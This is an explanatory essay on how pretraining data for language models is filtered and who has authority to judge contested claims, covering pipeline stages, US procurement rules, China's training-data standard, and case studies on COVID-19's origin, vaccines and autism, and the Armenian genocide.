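# Who decides what counts as incorrect when filtering pretraining data on contested topics

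## How pretraining data is filtered and where judgments about truth enter

A large language model is a computer program that learns to write by predicting text. Its developer assembles a corpus of documents, which can run to trillions of words, and adjusts the program until it is good at predicting what comes next in each document. This first and longest stage of training is called pretraining. It produces a base model, which can continue any text but does not yet behave like an assistant. In the later stages, called post-training, the developer uses examples, preferences and rewards to shape how the model answers people.

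Most pretraining text comes from the web, and developers discard most of what they collect there using filters, which are rules or programs that select which documents enter the corpus. Some filtering is uncontroversial, such as removing duplicate copies of a shop menu. Filtering is more contentious when it affects contested claims, on which informed people or institutions disagree over the facts, the values or the wording. When developers filter text on the causes of a war, the effects of a tax or the safety of a medicine, they also determine which claims appear in the pretraining data and how often. They therefore help decide what counts as incorrect, even if they only intend to remove junk.

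A developer choosing pretraining data does not yet know everything people will ask of the model, so the machine-learning researcher Sang Michael Xie argues in *What is data quality?* for keeping the selection as general as possible. Post-training is narrower because the developer is drawing out particular behaviours.

### One page through the pipeline

Consider an invented post on a café owner's website:

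> Raising the minimum wage ALWAYS kills jobs. Every study prooves it. I had to let two people go from my cafe last year and nobody at city hall cared. Somebody should run the morons who voted for this out of town.

Most developers would put this post through roughly the same steps, though the order varies. *Olmo 3* (2025), the technical report on an open model from the Allen Institute for AI, documents these steps unusually well. The team started with 252.6 billion documents from 104 snapshots of Common Crawl, the public archive of web pages behind most open corpora. The snapshots run through the end of 2024, and many of the documents are repeat captures of the same page.

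The archive stores each page as HTML, the code that tells a browser what to display, so the first task is to separate the café owner's sentences from the menus and advertisements around them. *DataComp-LM* (2024), a project that compares ways of building training sets, tested two dedicated extraction programs against the archive's own plain-text files. With the same filters applied afterwards, each program raised the trained model's score on a core set of benchmark tasks by at least 2.5 points over the plain-text files. *FLUX* (2026), which describes another pipeline, reports that the extractor Trafilatura produces cleaner but shorter text, while Resiliparse is faster and keeps more of the text.

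The developer next applies a block list, a list of sources whose text is always excluded. Olmo 3's block list covers spam and adult sites. In *CuraWeb*, Li, Zhou and colleagues (2026) used a list with similar targets to build an English corpus at the Chinese company Meituan, removing 2.3 billion of 41.4 billion documents, about 5.5%. This step checks only the web address, so the café owner's words don't affect the result. A small program then guesses the language of each page, and an English-only pipeline drops pages in other languages. Li and colleagues kept a page only if the program's confidence that it was English exceeded 0.5. This cut-off is a threshold, the score that separates kept documents from removed ones, and most of the later steps have one too.

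Heuristic rules count surface features such as words, symbols, repeated lines and stock spam phrases. The post has 41 words, so it would fail a widely copied set of rules from Gopher, a 2021 DeepMind model, which requires at least 50. It would pass the rule used by Li and colleagues, who lowered the minimum to 25 to keep short but informative pages. A profanity rule might still remove it. In *From Data to Device*, Gold, Schwirjow and colleagues (2026) filtered data for a small German model from the Fraunhofer research organisation, removing texts in which more than 0.5% of the words appear on a list of obscenities. If "morons" were on such a list, the post would exceed that limit, because one word in 41 is 2.4%.

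Modest changes to these numbers have large effects. With relaxed rules, Li and colleagues kept 34.2 billion of 39.1 billion documents; the original thresholds would have left 12.7 billion. The developer Reflection ran a similar check for its *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), applying the standard rules to web pages on mathematics, science and code that it had already selected for training. The rules would have removed 80 to 88% of that text. By Reflection's own standard, these would be wrongful removals, meaning removals of documents that do not have the fault the filter looks for. Both teams looked for errors in technical subjects and found them there, but the same rules also filter pages about subjects such as wages and wars.

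Deduplication then removes copies. The Olmo 3 team deleted exact copies, which made up 67% of the remaining documents, then near-copies, and finally cut long repeated passages from the pages that were left. If three hundred websites had reprinted the café owner's post, the corpus would keep one copy. If three hundred café owners had made the same complaint in their own words, all their posts would stay, so a popular claim can still appear many times. Deduplication also discards information. The team notes that the number of copies is a weak sign of quality, and the *Laguna M.1/XS.2 Technical Report* (2026) prefers to remove near-copies only within each snapshot, because pages that recur across snapshots are more likely to contain relevant facts.

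The remaining documents go to a quality classifier, a small model that scores them by a written rubric or by their similarity to a reference set of chosen good examples. For Olmo 3, the reference set is plain-language explanations from the ELI5 collection and three collections of assistant-style exchanges, and the contrasting examples are ordinary web text. A high score therefore means that a page reads like a helpful answer, which an angry post of four sentences probably does not.

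The last decision is how much of each kind of text to use. The Olmo 3 team sorted its pages into 24 topics, one of them politics, and ranked the pages within each topic by quality score. To set the proportions, it trained many very small models on different mixtures, tested each model on benchmark tasks, and chose the mixture with the best predicted results. Those tasks lean towards science, medicine, mathematics and code, and the chosen mixture sharply raised the share of science and software pages. The same calculation set the share of politics pages. Within each topic, the quality ranking determines which pages are removed and which are repeated. In one example the team gives, the bottom 40% of pages are removed and the top 5% appear seven times in the training data.

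| Stage in *Olmo 3* | Web documents left | Share of the crawl |
|---|---|---|
| Crawled pages | 252.6 billion | 100% |
| After block list, heuristic rules and English filter | 38.8 billion | 15.4% |
| After removal of exact copies | 12.8 billion | 5.1% |
| After removal of near-copies | 9.8 billion | 3.9% |
| After removal of repeated passages | 9.7 billion | 3.8% |
| After quality selection and topic mixing | 3.15 billion | 1.2% |

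About one crawled page in eighty reaches the model. That figure overstates the loss of distinct content because much of the crawl is duplicate. Roughly a third of the documents left after deduplication enter the final mixture. Other recent pipelines remove about as much. Reflection's general English web text shrank from 100.8 trillion tokens (the word fragments that models process) after exact deduplication to 6.7 trillion at the end of filtering.

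Some developers now also rewrite pages that narrowly fail the filter. Gold and colleagues had a model rewrite such pages as textbook passages or blog posts. Rewriting could remove the insult from the café owner's post but leave its claim about jobs intact.

### Four reasons for removing a page

Filtering can remove a page from the corpus because it is badly written, harmful, false or one-sided. The café owner's post could be removed for any of these reasons, and editing it shows how they differ. Correcting the spelling and capitals leaves the abuse of people who voted for the measure. Deleting the last sentence removes that abuse but leaves the false claim that economists' studies of the minimum wage all prove the same thing, when the studies disagree. If the owner softens the claim to "the higher minimum wage eliminated two jobs at my café, and some studies find losses elsewhere", every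 word may be true, but the post still omits the workers whose pay rose and the studies that found little loss of employment. The remaining objection is to the post's viewpoint, meaning the side it takes on a contested claim, whether or not its factual statements are true.

Bad writing, harm, falsehood and one-sidedness each call for a different kind of evidence. A reader can see bad writing on the page. To judge harm, someone must first set a policy on what the model should not learn from. Showing that a statement is false requires records, measurements or experts outside the page. Judging one-sidedness requires a view about what else a fair account would include, and people who disagree about the minimum wage will often disagree about that too.

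It is also doubtful that one-sidedness is a fault in a single page. A corpus made up entirely of partisan documents can represent a dispute fairly if it holds enough from each side. Xie argues more generally that scoring each document cannot capture the effect of the whole collection's composition, so quality is a property of the process that produces the data.

The reasons for removing a document are hard to recover afterwards. One developer might drop a 41-word post for having fewer than 50 words and another for being wrong about economics, and the training data would lack the same text either way. A length rule can remove more of one side of an argument without anyone intending it, if that side tends to write short posts and the other writes reports.

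### What filters measure in place of truth

Most widely used filters score text on style, educational value, toxicity or source, and do not check facts. *Beam Model Technical Report* lists the signals that Reflection first attached to each web page: language, length, repetition, blocked terms, the site's category on a public block list, and classifier scores for quality and technical content. None of these involves checking a statement against evidence. Reflection's safety filters look for sexual or otherwise unsuitable material and for personal data. *FLUX* divides undesirable web text into noise and semantically weak content, with no separate category for text that is fluent but false.

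Li and colleagues give the most explicit account. They had a large model grade half a million documents on nine qualities, then trained a small model to imitate the grades. Their quality filter uses four of the nine: writing, coherence, completeness and safety. They report that it rejects pages mainly for formatting defects, not for problems of "factual correctness or opinion quality". The rubric touches on truth under two other qualities. Logicality, which the filter doesn't use, marks a text down for "unsupported claims". Knowledge, which mentions factual adequacy, is used only later, when the team decides which surviving pages to favour.

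*JoyAI-LLM Flash* (2026), a report from the Chinese retailer JD.com, describes one exception, a limited attempt to judge truth directly. A specially trained model scores every document on several metrics, including "factual accuracy", grammar, coherence and information density. The developer then combines the scores and keeps only the documents rated high-quality. A model that scores a page without consulting other sources can check its claims only against what the model absorbed in training, and when the scores are combined, good prose may offset doubtful facts. On a contested claim, the accuracy score reflects which side the scoring model rates as more plausible.

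Filters rely on stand-ins for accuracy largely because checking claims directly would take too much work. Reflection had 97 billion pages left after removing exact copies, and no institution could research the claims in them. A stand-in may also work fairly well on average, since garbled pages and spam are poor sources of fact. It fails when both sides of a dispute include skilled writers, because writing quality then doesn't indicate who is right. For example, a filter can keep a well-edited denial of a documented massacre and remove a survivor's clumsy account of it.

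Developers test their filters by measuring how well models trained on the filtered text perform, not by checking whether the documents are true. Gold and colleagues trained trial models on text above different thresholds of educational quality, on a scale from 0 to 5. Raising the threshold to 2 improved results on German benchmarks and raising it to 3 brought no further gain, so they settled on 2. This procedure fits Xie's definition of data quality as how well a model trained on the data performs the tasks people want it for. In such a test, judgments about truth come from the benchmarks' answer keys. An answer key can reward knowledge of chemistry, but on questions where informed people disagree, it either contains no answer or counts one side's answer as correct.

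*Dolma* (2024), the report on an earlier corpus from the Allen Institute for AI, acknowledges in a footnote that the term "quality filter" describes the result poorly, and calls the selection criteria "inherently ideological". A Stanford survey by Ziems, Zhao and colleagues (2026), *Reflections and New Directions for Human-Centered Large Language Models*, likewise cites the definition of quality filters as a place where developers' values enter a model without being stated. Definitions of quality can also differ widely. When Reflection tested two popular open classifiers on a small set of hard cases that its staff had labelled good or bad by hand, they scored 0.65 and 0.52 on a measure where 0.5 is chance.

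Most of this indirect judging happens through classifiers, source lists and synthetic data. With a classifier, the decision about truth depends on the reference set or the rubric. With a source list, which blocks some sources or always admits others, it depends on the publisher's reputation. Gold and colleagues used a public block list from a university in Toulouse that has a "fake news" category, so a page on a listed site is removed whether or not its own statements are true. With synthetic data, which a model writes from scratch or by rephrasing existing documents, the decision depends on that model and the people who instruct it. JD.com raised the synthetic share above 60% of all text in one late stage of pretraining. Some of its synthetic text consists of web passages rewritten to keep their meaning, and a faithful rewrite also keeps their errors.

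## Who has the authority to set the standard

The people who assemble a training corpus decide what counts as incorrect in it, within limits that an employer, owner or government may impose. Nobody has general authority over that decision. Most of the people who make it never set out to judge a dispute.

### Corpus builders, data teams and owners

Few developers write all their own filters, so those who publish filtering rules and block lists influence many later models. Other developers adopted DeepMind's Gopher rules and the block list from the university in Toulouse because they were useful, though nobody had given either institution authority over later models. A developer who dislikes an inherited rule can change it, as Meituan's engineers did with the minimum word count, but only after checking what the rule removes.

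Inside a company, the data team writes the rubric, picks the reference set and chooses the thresholds. Reflection, for example, judged its classifiers against test cases that a few employees had labelled by hand, using their own sense of a good page.

Researchers have rarely studied pretraining teams at work. The nearest evidence comes from *A Taxonomy of Challenges to Curating Fair Datasets* (Zhao, Scheuerman and colleagues, 2024), which is based on interviews with 30 people from universities and companies between November 2023 and March 2024. Each had built at least one text or image dataset that they intended to be fair, so they had probably thought harder than the average pretraining team about whose views a dataset leaves out.

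Even so, they often settled for less than they wanted. One covered only Spanish and Arabic because there wasn't enough training data in other languages. Others used medical categories with only two genders, against their own beliefs, because they had no practical alternative. One counted more than two dozen definitions of fairness in the literature.

Curators sometimes left decisions to people they barely knew. One curator let translators choose the wording of Spanish labels. Companies that supply annotators, the workers who label data, sometimes conceal who those workers are, so a curator can't tell whose judgement the labels reflect. Even a curator who offered $75 to $100 an hour had trouble finding medical experts.

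Curators commonly have several annotators label each item and keep the majority's label. If seven of ten annotators mark a passage about a disputed border as inaccurate, the dataset records only "inaccurate", and a classifier is trained on it without the three dissenting labels. One interviewee warned that majority voting can "squash or stifle diverse opinions" on subjective tasks. Academic reviewers may also take low agreement as a sign of poor data, which makes it harder for curators to preserve disagreement. Another interviewee described quality filters that discard African-American and Hispanic-American vernacular. In these accounts, the standard comes more from the field's habits and the available data than from anyone's considered view of what is correct.

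A company's owner can overrule its data team. In 2025 Elon Musk, who controls xAI, announced that the company would use its own model to rewrite its training corpus. An owner can also order such a change privately, and outsiders would then have little chance of detecting it.

### The US order on "woke AI"

President Trump signed Executive Order 14319 on 23 July 2025, and the Federal Register printed it as *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government* (2025). It applies only to models that federal agencies buy, and its preamble advises hesitancy about regulating models in the private market. Agencies may buy only language models "developed in accordance with" two principles:

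- **Truth-seeking.** A model must answer factual questions truthfully and give priority to historical accuracy, scientific inquiry and objectivity. It must acknowledge uncertainty where reliable information is incomplete or contradictory.
- **Ideological neutrality.** A model must be a nonpartisan tool that does not manipulate answers in favour of "ideological dogmas such as DEI", meaning diversity, equity and inclusion. Developers must not intentionally encode partisan or ideological judgments in its outputs, unless the user prompts those judgments or can readily see them.

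The order doesn't define neutrality, but its preamble lists what the President counts as DEI. The list includes suppressing facts about race or sex, which is a complaint about falsehood. It also includes "incorporation of concepts" such as unconscious bias and systemic racism. Scholars disagree about how much those concepts explain, so this is a complaint about viewpoint. A defender of the order can fairly reply that its operative text forbids hidden slant, not discussion of the concepts, and that a vendor may satisfy the neutrality principle by disclosing its judgments. But officials still have to decide which judgments are ideological.

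The White House Office of Management and Budget (OMB) turned the order into instructions for agencies in *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (2025), also known as M-26-04. The guidance restates the neutrality principle without the words "such as DEI". Agencies had to put the two principles into new contracts immediately and update their purchasing policies by 11 March 2026. The guidance lapses in December 2027 unless OMB's director extends it.

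Agencies must request four things from a vendor: an acceptable use policy, guidance for users, a channel for complaints, and a document summarizing the model, system or data. An agency that wants more assurance may also ask what the developer did in pretraining and post-training that affects the factuality of outputs. It may ask for the results of bias tests, such as pairs of prompts on political topics, and for information about any changes the developer made to satisfy a foreign government.

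Both principles describe a model's outputs, and neither document sets a rule for what a training corpus may contain. The phrase "developed in accordance with" and the ban on intentional encoding could cover a data team that deliberately removed one side's documents, but an agency would have to find the slant in the model's answers. The guidance mentions pretraining only among the optional questions, and it discourages agencies from demanding sensitive technical data. When an agency builds its own model, however, the guidance calls for a record of how the agency conducted pretraining.

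In *White House Takes Aim at Biased AI in Government, Leaves Key Gaps*, Merve Hickok (2026) of the Center for AI and Digital Policy, an advocacy group, objects that the guidance includes no request for the sources of training data and lets vendors evaluate their own models. Hickok's main example is xAI's Grok, which produced claims of a "white genocide" in South Africa and output that cast doubt on the Holocaust's death toll, yet remained in wide federal use. The example is good evidence of weak enforcement but poor evidence about training data, because xAI blamed the South African episode on an unauthorised change to the chatbot's instructions. Testing outputs can reveal a slanted answer, but not whether the corpus, the post-training or the instructions caused it.

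The General Services Administration (GSA), which buys goods and services for much of the federal government, came closer to a rule on data in a June 2026 draft contract clause. According to the law firm Jenner & Block's summary, *GSA Issues a Revised Proposed Clause Governing AI Data Safeguarding Requirements*, contractors would have had to "ensure" compliance with the principles. The draft also listed the selection of training data as one way ideological content might enter a model.

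The final clause, which took effect on 19 October 2026, omits most of that language. Will (2026) reports in *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts* that the agency dropped the ban on partisan or ideological judgments. Contractors must now use "reasonable efforts to design, train, and configure" a model to answer factual questions accurately and objectively. Only the word "train" still connects the clause to the corpus. The government may still run automated tests for "unsolicited ideological content", among other things, and may suspend a model at any time. A contractor has seven days to report a material change that makes outputs markedly more biased or less truthful.

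In *‘Hallelujah’*, Will (2026) collected reactions to the change. Jessica Tillipman, a procurement scholar at George Washington University, thought the cuts showed that the original requirement was unworkable. Corynne McSherry of the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a civil-liberties group, accepted testing for bias but objected that "ideological content" means different things to different people. Quinn Anex-Ries of the Center for Democracy & Technology saw less room for political misuse, though an official could still use the remaining wording to pressure a vendor.

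The clause is provisional even at the GSA, which issued it as a departure from its normal regulations. The law firm Wiley Rein explains in *GSA Releases Final Language of AI Contract Clause* (2026) that formal rulemaking will follow. Other departments have kept the original principles. The Department of Energy made them mandatory policy in May 2026 through its *Acquisition Letter No. AL-2026-05* (2026). According to Harper's *Pentagon issues guidance on AI procurements* (2026), the Pentagon's head of acquisition policy, John Tenaglia, told buyers on 20 October that compliance was compulsory and sent them model contract language, which they may adapt to each purchase. Contracts for the same AI model may therefore be worded differently from one federal buyer to the next.

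### China's rules for training data

Chinese regulators regulate training data directly. The standards committee TC260 first set out the requirements in a technical document, *Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (TC260-003, 2024). A national standard from the Standardization Administration of China, GB/T 45654-2025, succeeded it on 1 November 2025 and has the same English title in the translation by Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology. The standard covers services for the public, mainly those that could shape public opinion or mobilise people, and its definition of training data expressly includes pretraining data.

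A provider must sample each source before collecting from it. A source can be a web domain, a data supplier or an entire open dataset. If more than 5% of the content contains "illegal and unhealthy information", the provider may not collect from that source. After collection, the provider samples again and applies the same limit. It must then filter everything that passed, using keywords, classifiers, human checks or other methods.

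If a news site has 1,000 articles and 60 contain prohibited content, the site is over the limit and the provider loses all 1,000, including the 940 that don't break the rule. If only 40 contain prohibited content, the site passes, and the later filter should remove only those 40. A few borderline labels can therefore determine whether the whole archive of a source near the limit is excluded. The result also depends partly on chance, because the provider checks only a sample of the site.

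An appendix to the standard lists 31 types of risk in five groups. Most of what counts toward the 5% limit falls under the first four groups, which contain 29 of the types.

| Group | Types | Examples | Within the 29? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Violations of "socialist core values" | 8 | Inciting subversion, harming the national image, undermining national unity, spreading false and harmful information | Yes |
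| Discrimination | 9 | By ethnicity, belief, region or gender | Yes |
| Commercial violations | 5 | Infringing intellectual property, disclosing trade secrets | Yes |
| Violations of other people's rights | 7 | Defamation, invasion of privacy | Yes |
| Failings in sensitive services such as medical information | 2 | Gross inaccuracy, unhelpful content | No |

Falsehood is a small part of this scheme. The 29 types include information that is both false and harmful, but a harmless error doesn't count. Gross inaccuracy, defined in the standard by comparison with common scientific knowledge or "mainstream perception", appears only in the fifth group. A true statement can also count against a source. An accurate report of an official cover-up might harm the national image, and the wording of that category doesn't exempt accurate reports. Several of the political categories depend on the side a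 document takes or the effect it may have, so a provider can apply them without checking whether the document is correct.

The standard also suggests how an assessor might check the result. People examine at least 4,000 items of each kind of data, such as text or images, and at least 96% must pass. Software examines at least 10% of the data, and at least 98% must pass. The provider keeps a list of at least 10,000 keywords, including at least 200 for each type of risk in the first group, and updates it every week. Keywords are crude here, because essays for and against separatism will share much of their vocabulary.

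Assessors also use a bank of at least 500 questions that the model should answer, on subjects including China's political system, history and "heroic martyrs". A provider therefore can't satisfy them by making its model refuse every sensitive question, and what the model learned about those subjects matters.

TC260's 2024 document barred providers from training on any information that Chinese law requires networks to block. The new standard's section on training data omits this provision. The omission may matter little, since the last item in the first group of risks covers all other content that laws and regulations prohibit. Both versions require a "reasonable" combination of foreign and domestic sources, but neither gives a ratio.

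The new standard's legal force is indirect. A commercial catalogue entry, *Basic security requirements for generative artificial intelligence service* (2025), classes it as "Recommended". But under the 2024 document, companies were to assess themselves against its requirements and submit the report when they filed their services with the authorities. The new standard supports the same filing system, so a company that wants to launch a chatbot has good reason to follow it. The Georgetown translators doubt that the stricter measures are enforceable while Chinese developers compete so fiercely. Baidu, Alibaba Cloud, Huawei Cloud and DeepSeek are among the organisations that drafted the standard, alongside universities and a research institute of the Ministry of Public Security.

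Governments can also influence a corpus without regulating developers. The European Union's sanctions on Russian state media target the publishers, and domestic censorship changes what text is available to collect. *AI chatbots at risk of spreading govt restrictions on online speech* (2026), an Associated Press story carried by ABC News, describes two studies that looked for state influence in chatbots. In one, the Meta Oversight Board, a semi-independent body that reviews Meta's content decisions, tested ten commercial models with seven kinds of political request, in English and as a user in Australia. The models were much more likely to criticise authorities in countries such as Japan and Chile than in countries that punish such criticism, such as Thailand and Saudi Arabia. The board couldn't determine the cause, which might be the training data or the companies' caution about legal risk.

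The second study, by scholars at American universities, appeared in *Nature* in May 2026 and compared chatbots' answers in different languages. ChatGPT answered in English that China is not generally considered a democracy, but when asked in Chinese, it said that this depends on the definition. The researchers attributed such differences to text that governments had influenced, but found no evidence that any government had done so to sway chatbots.

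### What could justify the authority

The power to choose a corpus does not give anyone the right to settle disputes for users of the resulting model. People defend that right on several grounds, each of which justifies some decisions better than others.

Expertise is a better basis for authority than office or ownership when a claim has a settled factual answer. A historian can recognise a forged decree, an epidemiologist can spot a trial too small to support its conclusion, and both can give reasons that other specialists can check. The people who choose training data, however, are usually experts in machine learning. Specialists in the disputed subjects would improve the factual judgments, but somebody has to select them, and their knowledge can't settle disputes about values. An economist can estimate how many jobs a higher minimum wage will eliminate, but can't establish by economics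 alone whether a pay rise for everyone else is worth those losses.

A government can claim a legal mandate. In a democracy, voters can remove the people who made the rule, and courts can review it. The text is also public, so those affected can contest it, as critics of the GSA's clause did through two rounds of comment before the agency cut the disputed language. No data team offers comparable checks. But a government is a party to many of the disputes it would judge, including those about its wars, history and officials. Under the Chinese category for harm to the national image, for example, the state judges material about itself. Elections reduce this problem but don't remove it, because a party can win an election and still be wrong about a vaccine.

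The American order can rest on the narrower claim that a buyer may set terms for what it buys, and the government has no duty to buy a model it considers slanted. But pretraining is expensive, so a developer may prefer to train one model for every customer. If a federal contract required changes to the corpus, people who never dealt with the government could end up using the altered model.

AI companies can defend their authority to set the standard by appealing to freedom of the press. A newspaper's owner may choose its editorial line, and most democracies consider that safer than letting officials choose it. An AI company likewise pays for its model and is legally liable for some of the harm the model does. Ownership gives the company a right to choose, but it doesn't show that the company chose correctly. The comparison with newspapers is also weaker for users, because someone who buys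 a newspaper can read what it printed and usually knows its politics, while someone who asks a chatbot about a war can't see which accounts of the war the developer removed.

Public participation would give the people affected by filtering a say in it. They may notice omissions that engineers miss, such as the loss of a dialect that a filter treats as bad grammar. The best-known experiments let participants influence how models behave, but not the choice of pretraining data. In 2023 Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project, a non-profit, invited about 1,000 Americans to propose and vote on principles for a chatbot, and Anthropic used the result in post-training. The same year OpenAI funded ten teams to test democratic ways of deciding how its models should behave.

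In BigScience, a volunteer research project that the company Hugging Face coordinated in 2021 and 2022, members nominated sources in many languages, and those sources supplied more than half of a large pretraining corpus. Fluent speakers also helped set the filters for much of the rest. Most of these volunteers were researchers, though, and they chose sources and languages rather than ruling on contested claims.

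A vote on a contested claim would measure opinion rather than truth, and it would repeat the majority-label problem from the curators' interviews on a larger scale. Citizens of one country might also outvote the people of another on the latter's own history. Participation is more promising for setting selection rules, such as which languages and communities a corpus should include, than for judging individual claims.

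Competition between models could make agreement on a standard unnecessary. If several developers judge disputed material differently, no single error reaches everyone, and users can compare answers and switch. This argument holds only to the extent that the models differ. Many developers start from Common Crawl, copy the same heuristic rules and use public block lists. Some also train on text generated by another company's model, so a mistake can pass between competitors. The Oversight Board found its pattern across ten models in aggregate, although several companies had built them. Users may also prefer a model that agrees with them to one that is right. And they can't choose between corpora they know nothing about, a problem that disclosure laws have only begun to address.

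## Writing a rule for when a disputed claim is incorrect

Whoever sets the standard must turn it into instructions that a labeller can apply to a page. The labeller may be an employee, a contractor or a language model, and a classifier trained on the labels may then sort billions of documents. Suppose a data team starts with the rule "Remove a document if it makes an incorrect claim." Two careful labellers could follow it and still disagree about most political pages. The team also has to specify which kinds of claim can be incorrect, how to establish that one is, how sure the labeller must be, and what counts as making a claim.

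### Four kinds of claim

This invented paragraph resembles thousands of opinion pieces:

> New Jersey raised its minimum wage from $4.25 to $5.05 an hour in 1992. The increase cost fast-food workers their jobs. No state should put some people out of work to give others a raise. Legislators should repeal this job-killing mandate.

The date and the amounts are settled facts that anyone can check in public records. Whether the increase caused job losses is an open factual question. It has an answer, but economists who have studied it disagree. The claim that no state should trade some people's jobs for other people's pay is a value judgment. "Job-killing mandate" is a choice of words, and a supporter might call the same statute a living-wage law.

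If the writer had put the new wage at $6.05, a labeller could mark the figure incorrect. The labeller should mark the sentence about lost jobs "disputed" at most. The value judgment can't be factually incorrect, and neither can the choice of words, unless the word has a definition with testable conditions.

However, a filter usually keeps or removes whole documents, so the guideline must also set how much error to allow. A filter that removed every document containing an error would discard long documents more often than short ones, even if they were equally accurate. If each factual statement had a 1% chance of being wrong, independently of the others, a page with 100 statements would have a 63% chance of containing at least one error. The filter would then remove most encyclopedia articles of that length. Judging only the document's main claim is more workable, though labellers will sometimes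 disagree about which claim that is.

### Four tests of correctness

A labeller can judge a factual claim by expert consensus, marking it incorrect if nearly all the specialists who study it reject it. The labeller doesn't need to understand the evidence, but someone has to decide who counts as a specialist and how much dissent a consensus allows.

A rule can count a claim as incorrect when it contradicts an official body, whose position is easier to look up. During the COVID-19 pandemic, YouTube removed medical claims that contradicted local health authorities or the World Health Organization. Such positions are public and dated, but official bodies answer to governments and sometimes contradict one another.

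A labeller can also check the claim against direct evidence (studies, documents and measurements). Only this test examines what would make the claim true or false, but it is the slowest, and two labellers may interpret the same study differently.

Finally, a team can recruit raters with different political views and mark a claim incorrect only if raters from every political group reject it. In *Scaling up fact-checking using the wisdom of crowds*, Jennifer Allen and colleagues (2021) had laypeople rate 207 news articles based on their headlines and opening sentences. The average ratings of small, politically balanced groups agreed with those of three professional fact-checkers about as well as the fact-checkers' ratings agreed with one another.

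The social network X uses a more elaborate version for Community Notes, the corrections that users attach to posts. Its program models each rating of a note roughly as follows:

rating ≈ overall average + rater's generosity + note's general appeal + (rater's viewpoint × note's viewpoint)

X's Community Notes algorithm estimates the viewpoints of raters and notes from past ratings. If only one camp likes a note, the algorithm attributes the high ratings to shared viewpoints, and its estimate of the note's general appeal stays low. X shows the note only if that estimate is high enough, which normally requires support from people who usually disagree.

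On four well-known disputes these tests often produce different labels.

| Claim | Expert consensus | Official bodies | Direct evidence | Raters of differing politics |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| COVID-19 came from a laboratory | Less likely than a natural origin | Divided | Inconclusive | Majorities of both US parties believed it in 2023 |
| Vaccines cause autism | Incorrect | WHO rejects it; a US agency calls it not ruled out | Large studies find no link | Partly divided by party |
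| The killing of the Ottoman Armenians was not genocide | Incorrect | Turkey against the US Congress and many others | Strong evidence of massacre; intent requires inference | Depends on the raters' country |
| Raising the minimum wage reduces employment | No consensus | Depends on the body and the size of the increase | Mixed | Divided |

### The origin of COVID-19

On 8 February 2021 Facebook, after consulting the WHO and others, began removing posts that claimed the virus that causes COVID-19 was man-made. It stopped on 26 May. Nobody had shown in those 15 weeks that the claim was true, but 18 scientists had argued in a letter to *Science* that a laboratory accident and a natural spillover both remained viable explanations. The same day Facebook reversed its policy, President Biden told US intelligence agencies to intensify their investigation into the virus's origin.

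The wording of the claim mattered because a virus can escape from a laboratory without anyone having engineered it. Posts about engineering and posts about an accident share most of their vocabulary, so a filter aimed at one will often catch the other. Later official assessments mostly agreed about engineering but split over an accident. In June 2023 the US intelligence community reported that almost all its agencies thought nobody had genetically engineered the virus. The FBI and the Department of Energy leaned towards a laboratory accident, and the CIA joined them in January 2025 with low confidence. That April the White House published a web page presenting a laboratory leak as the true origin. Two months later, a WHO advisory group concluded that the available evidence favoured a spillover from animals, but that it could not rule out a laboratory accident because China had not shared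 the records the group requested.

Specialists were less divided than governments about the origin of COVID-19. In a 2024 survey by the Global Catastrophic Risk Institute, a think tank, 168 experts gave a natural origin an average probability of 77% and a research-related accident 21%. Polls in 2023 found that majorities of both Democrats and Republicans believed the virus had leaked from a laboratory. A data team that treated agreement between the parties as evidence of correctness would therefore have labelled the explanation that experts considered more likely as incorrect.

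### Vaccines and autism

Until November 2025, the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC), the US public health agency, said on its website that studies had shown no link between vaccines and autism. It rewrote the page on 19 November, as The Transmitter's *Autism scientists push back on CDC’s inaccurate vaccine claims* recounts. In the new version, *Autism and Vaccines*, the agency calls "vaccines do not cause autism" "not an evidence-based claim" because studies have not ruled out a link with the vaccines given to infants. The agency kept the same sentence as a heading, according to a footnote, under an agreement with Bill Cassidy, the chair of the Senate health committee.

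The CDC edited the page again in July 2026. According to Disability Scoop's *CDC Faces Renewed Criticism Over Stance On Autism, Vaccines* (2026), it replaced the footnote with a statement that scientists have not identified autism's root causes, and changed nothing else. Cassidy called the edit a "sign of good faith" and agreed to support the administration's nominee to run the agency, though he told CNN the page was still wrong.

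Other official statements contradict the page. When the CDC made the November change, The Washington Times (2025) found that another page on the agency's site still reported "no relationship between vaccines and autism". That same month, a WHO committee examined 31 studies published between 2010 and August 2025 and again found no causal link, according to UN News' *WHO expert group reaffirms no link between vaccines and autism* (2025). A guideline based on "the official position" would have to specify which body's position it means and, for the CDC, which page.

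Expert consensus and the direct evidence both give a clear label here, but a labeller needs some skill to read the direct evidence. In its text, the CDC separates the vaccine against measles, mumps and rubella (MMR) from the other infant vaccines. It acknowledges that expert reviews found, with a high strength of evidence, no association between MMR and autism, though it disputes the quality of the studies. For the vaccine against diphtheria, tetanus and pertussis, it quotes a 2012 Institute of Medicine review that found the evidence "inadequate to accept or reject" a causal relationship.

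The quotation is genuine, and "studies have not ruled out" a link may be literally true, but it would also be true of many other suspected causes. As Alison Singer of the Autism Science Foundation pointed out to CBS News, researchers can't run a study showing that one thing does not cause another. They can only look for an effect repeatedly and fail to find it. A labeller who checks each sentence separately might pass a page that leaves readers with a false belief.

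The page also cites a large Danish study that found no increased risk from the aluminium in some vaccines. It then highlights a supplementary figure showing, for children born in certain years, a 67% higher risk of Asperger's syndrome per milligram of aluminium. A study with many comparisons is likely to produce some raised risks by chance, and a labeller who doesn't know that could mistake this one for a real effect.

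The government's position has since moved further from the evidence. In August 2026 President Trump ordered a reduction in childhood vaccines and publicly blamed them for the rise in autism. Seitz and Armour (2026) reported in *Kennedy’s Quiet Hunt for Autism Culprits Stalls as Trump Orders Baseless Changes* that the health secretary, Robert F. Kennedy Jr., had by then spent more than a year looking for causes of autism without producing evidence of a link to vaccines.

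### The Armenian genocide

From 1915 the Ottoman government deported most of its Armenian subjects, and hundreds of thousands died in massacres, on forced marches and from hunger. Most estimates of the death toll range from about 600,000 to 1.5 million. The Turkish government accepts that many Armenians died, but it attributes the deaths to war, disease and fighting between communities and rejects the word "genocide".

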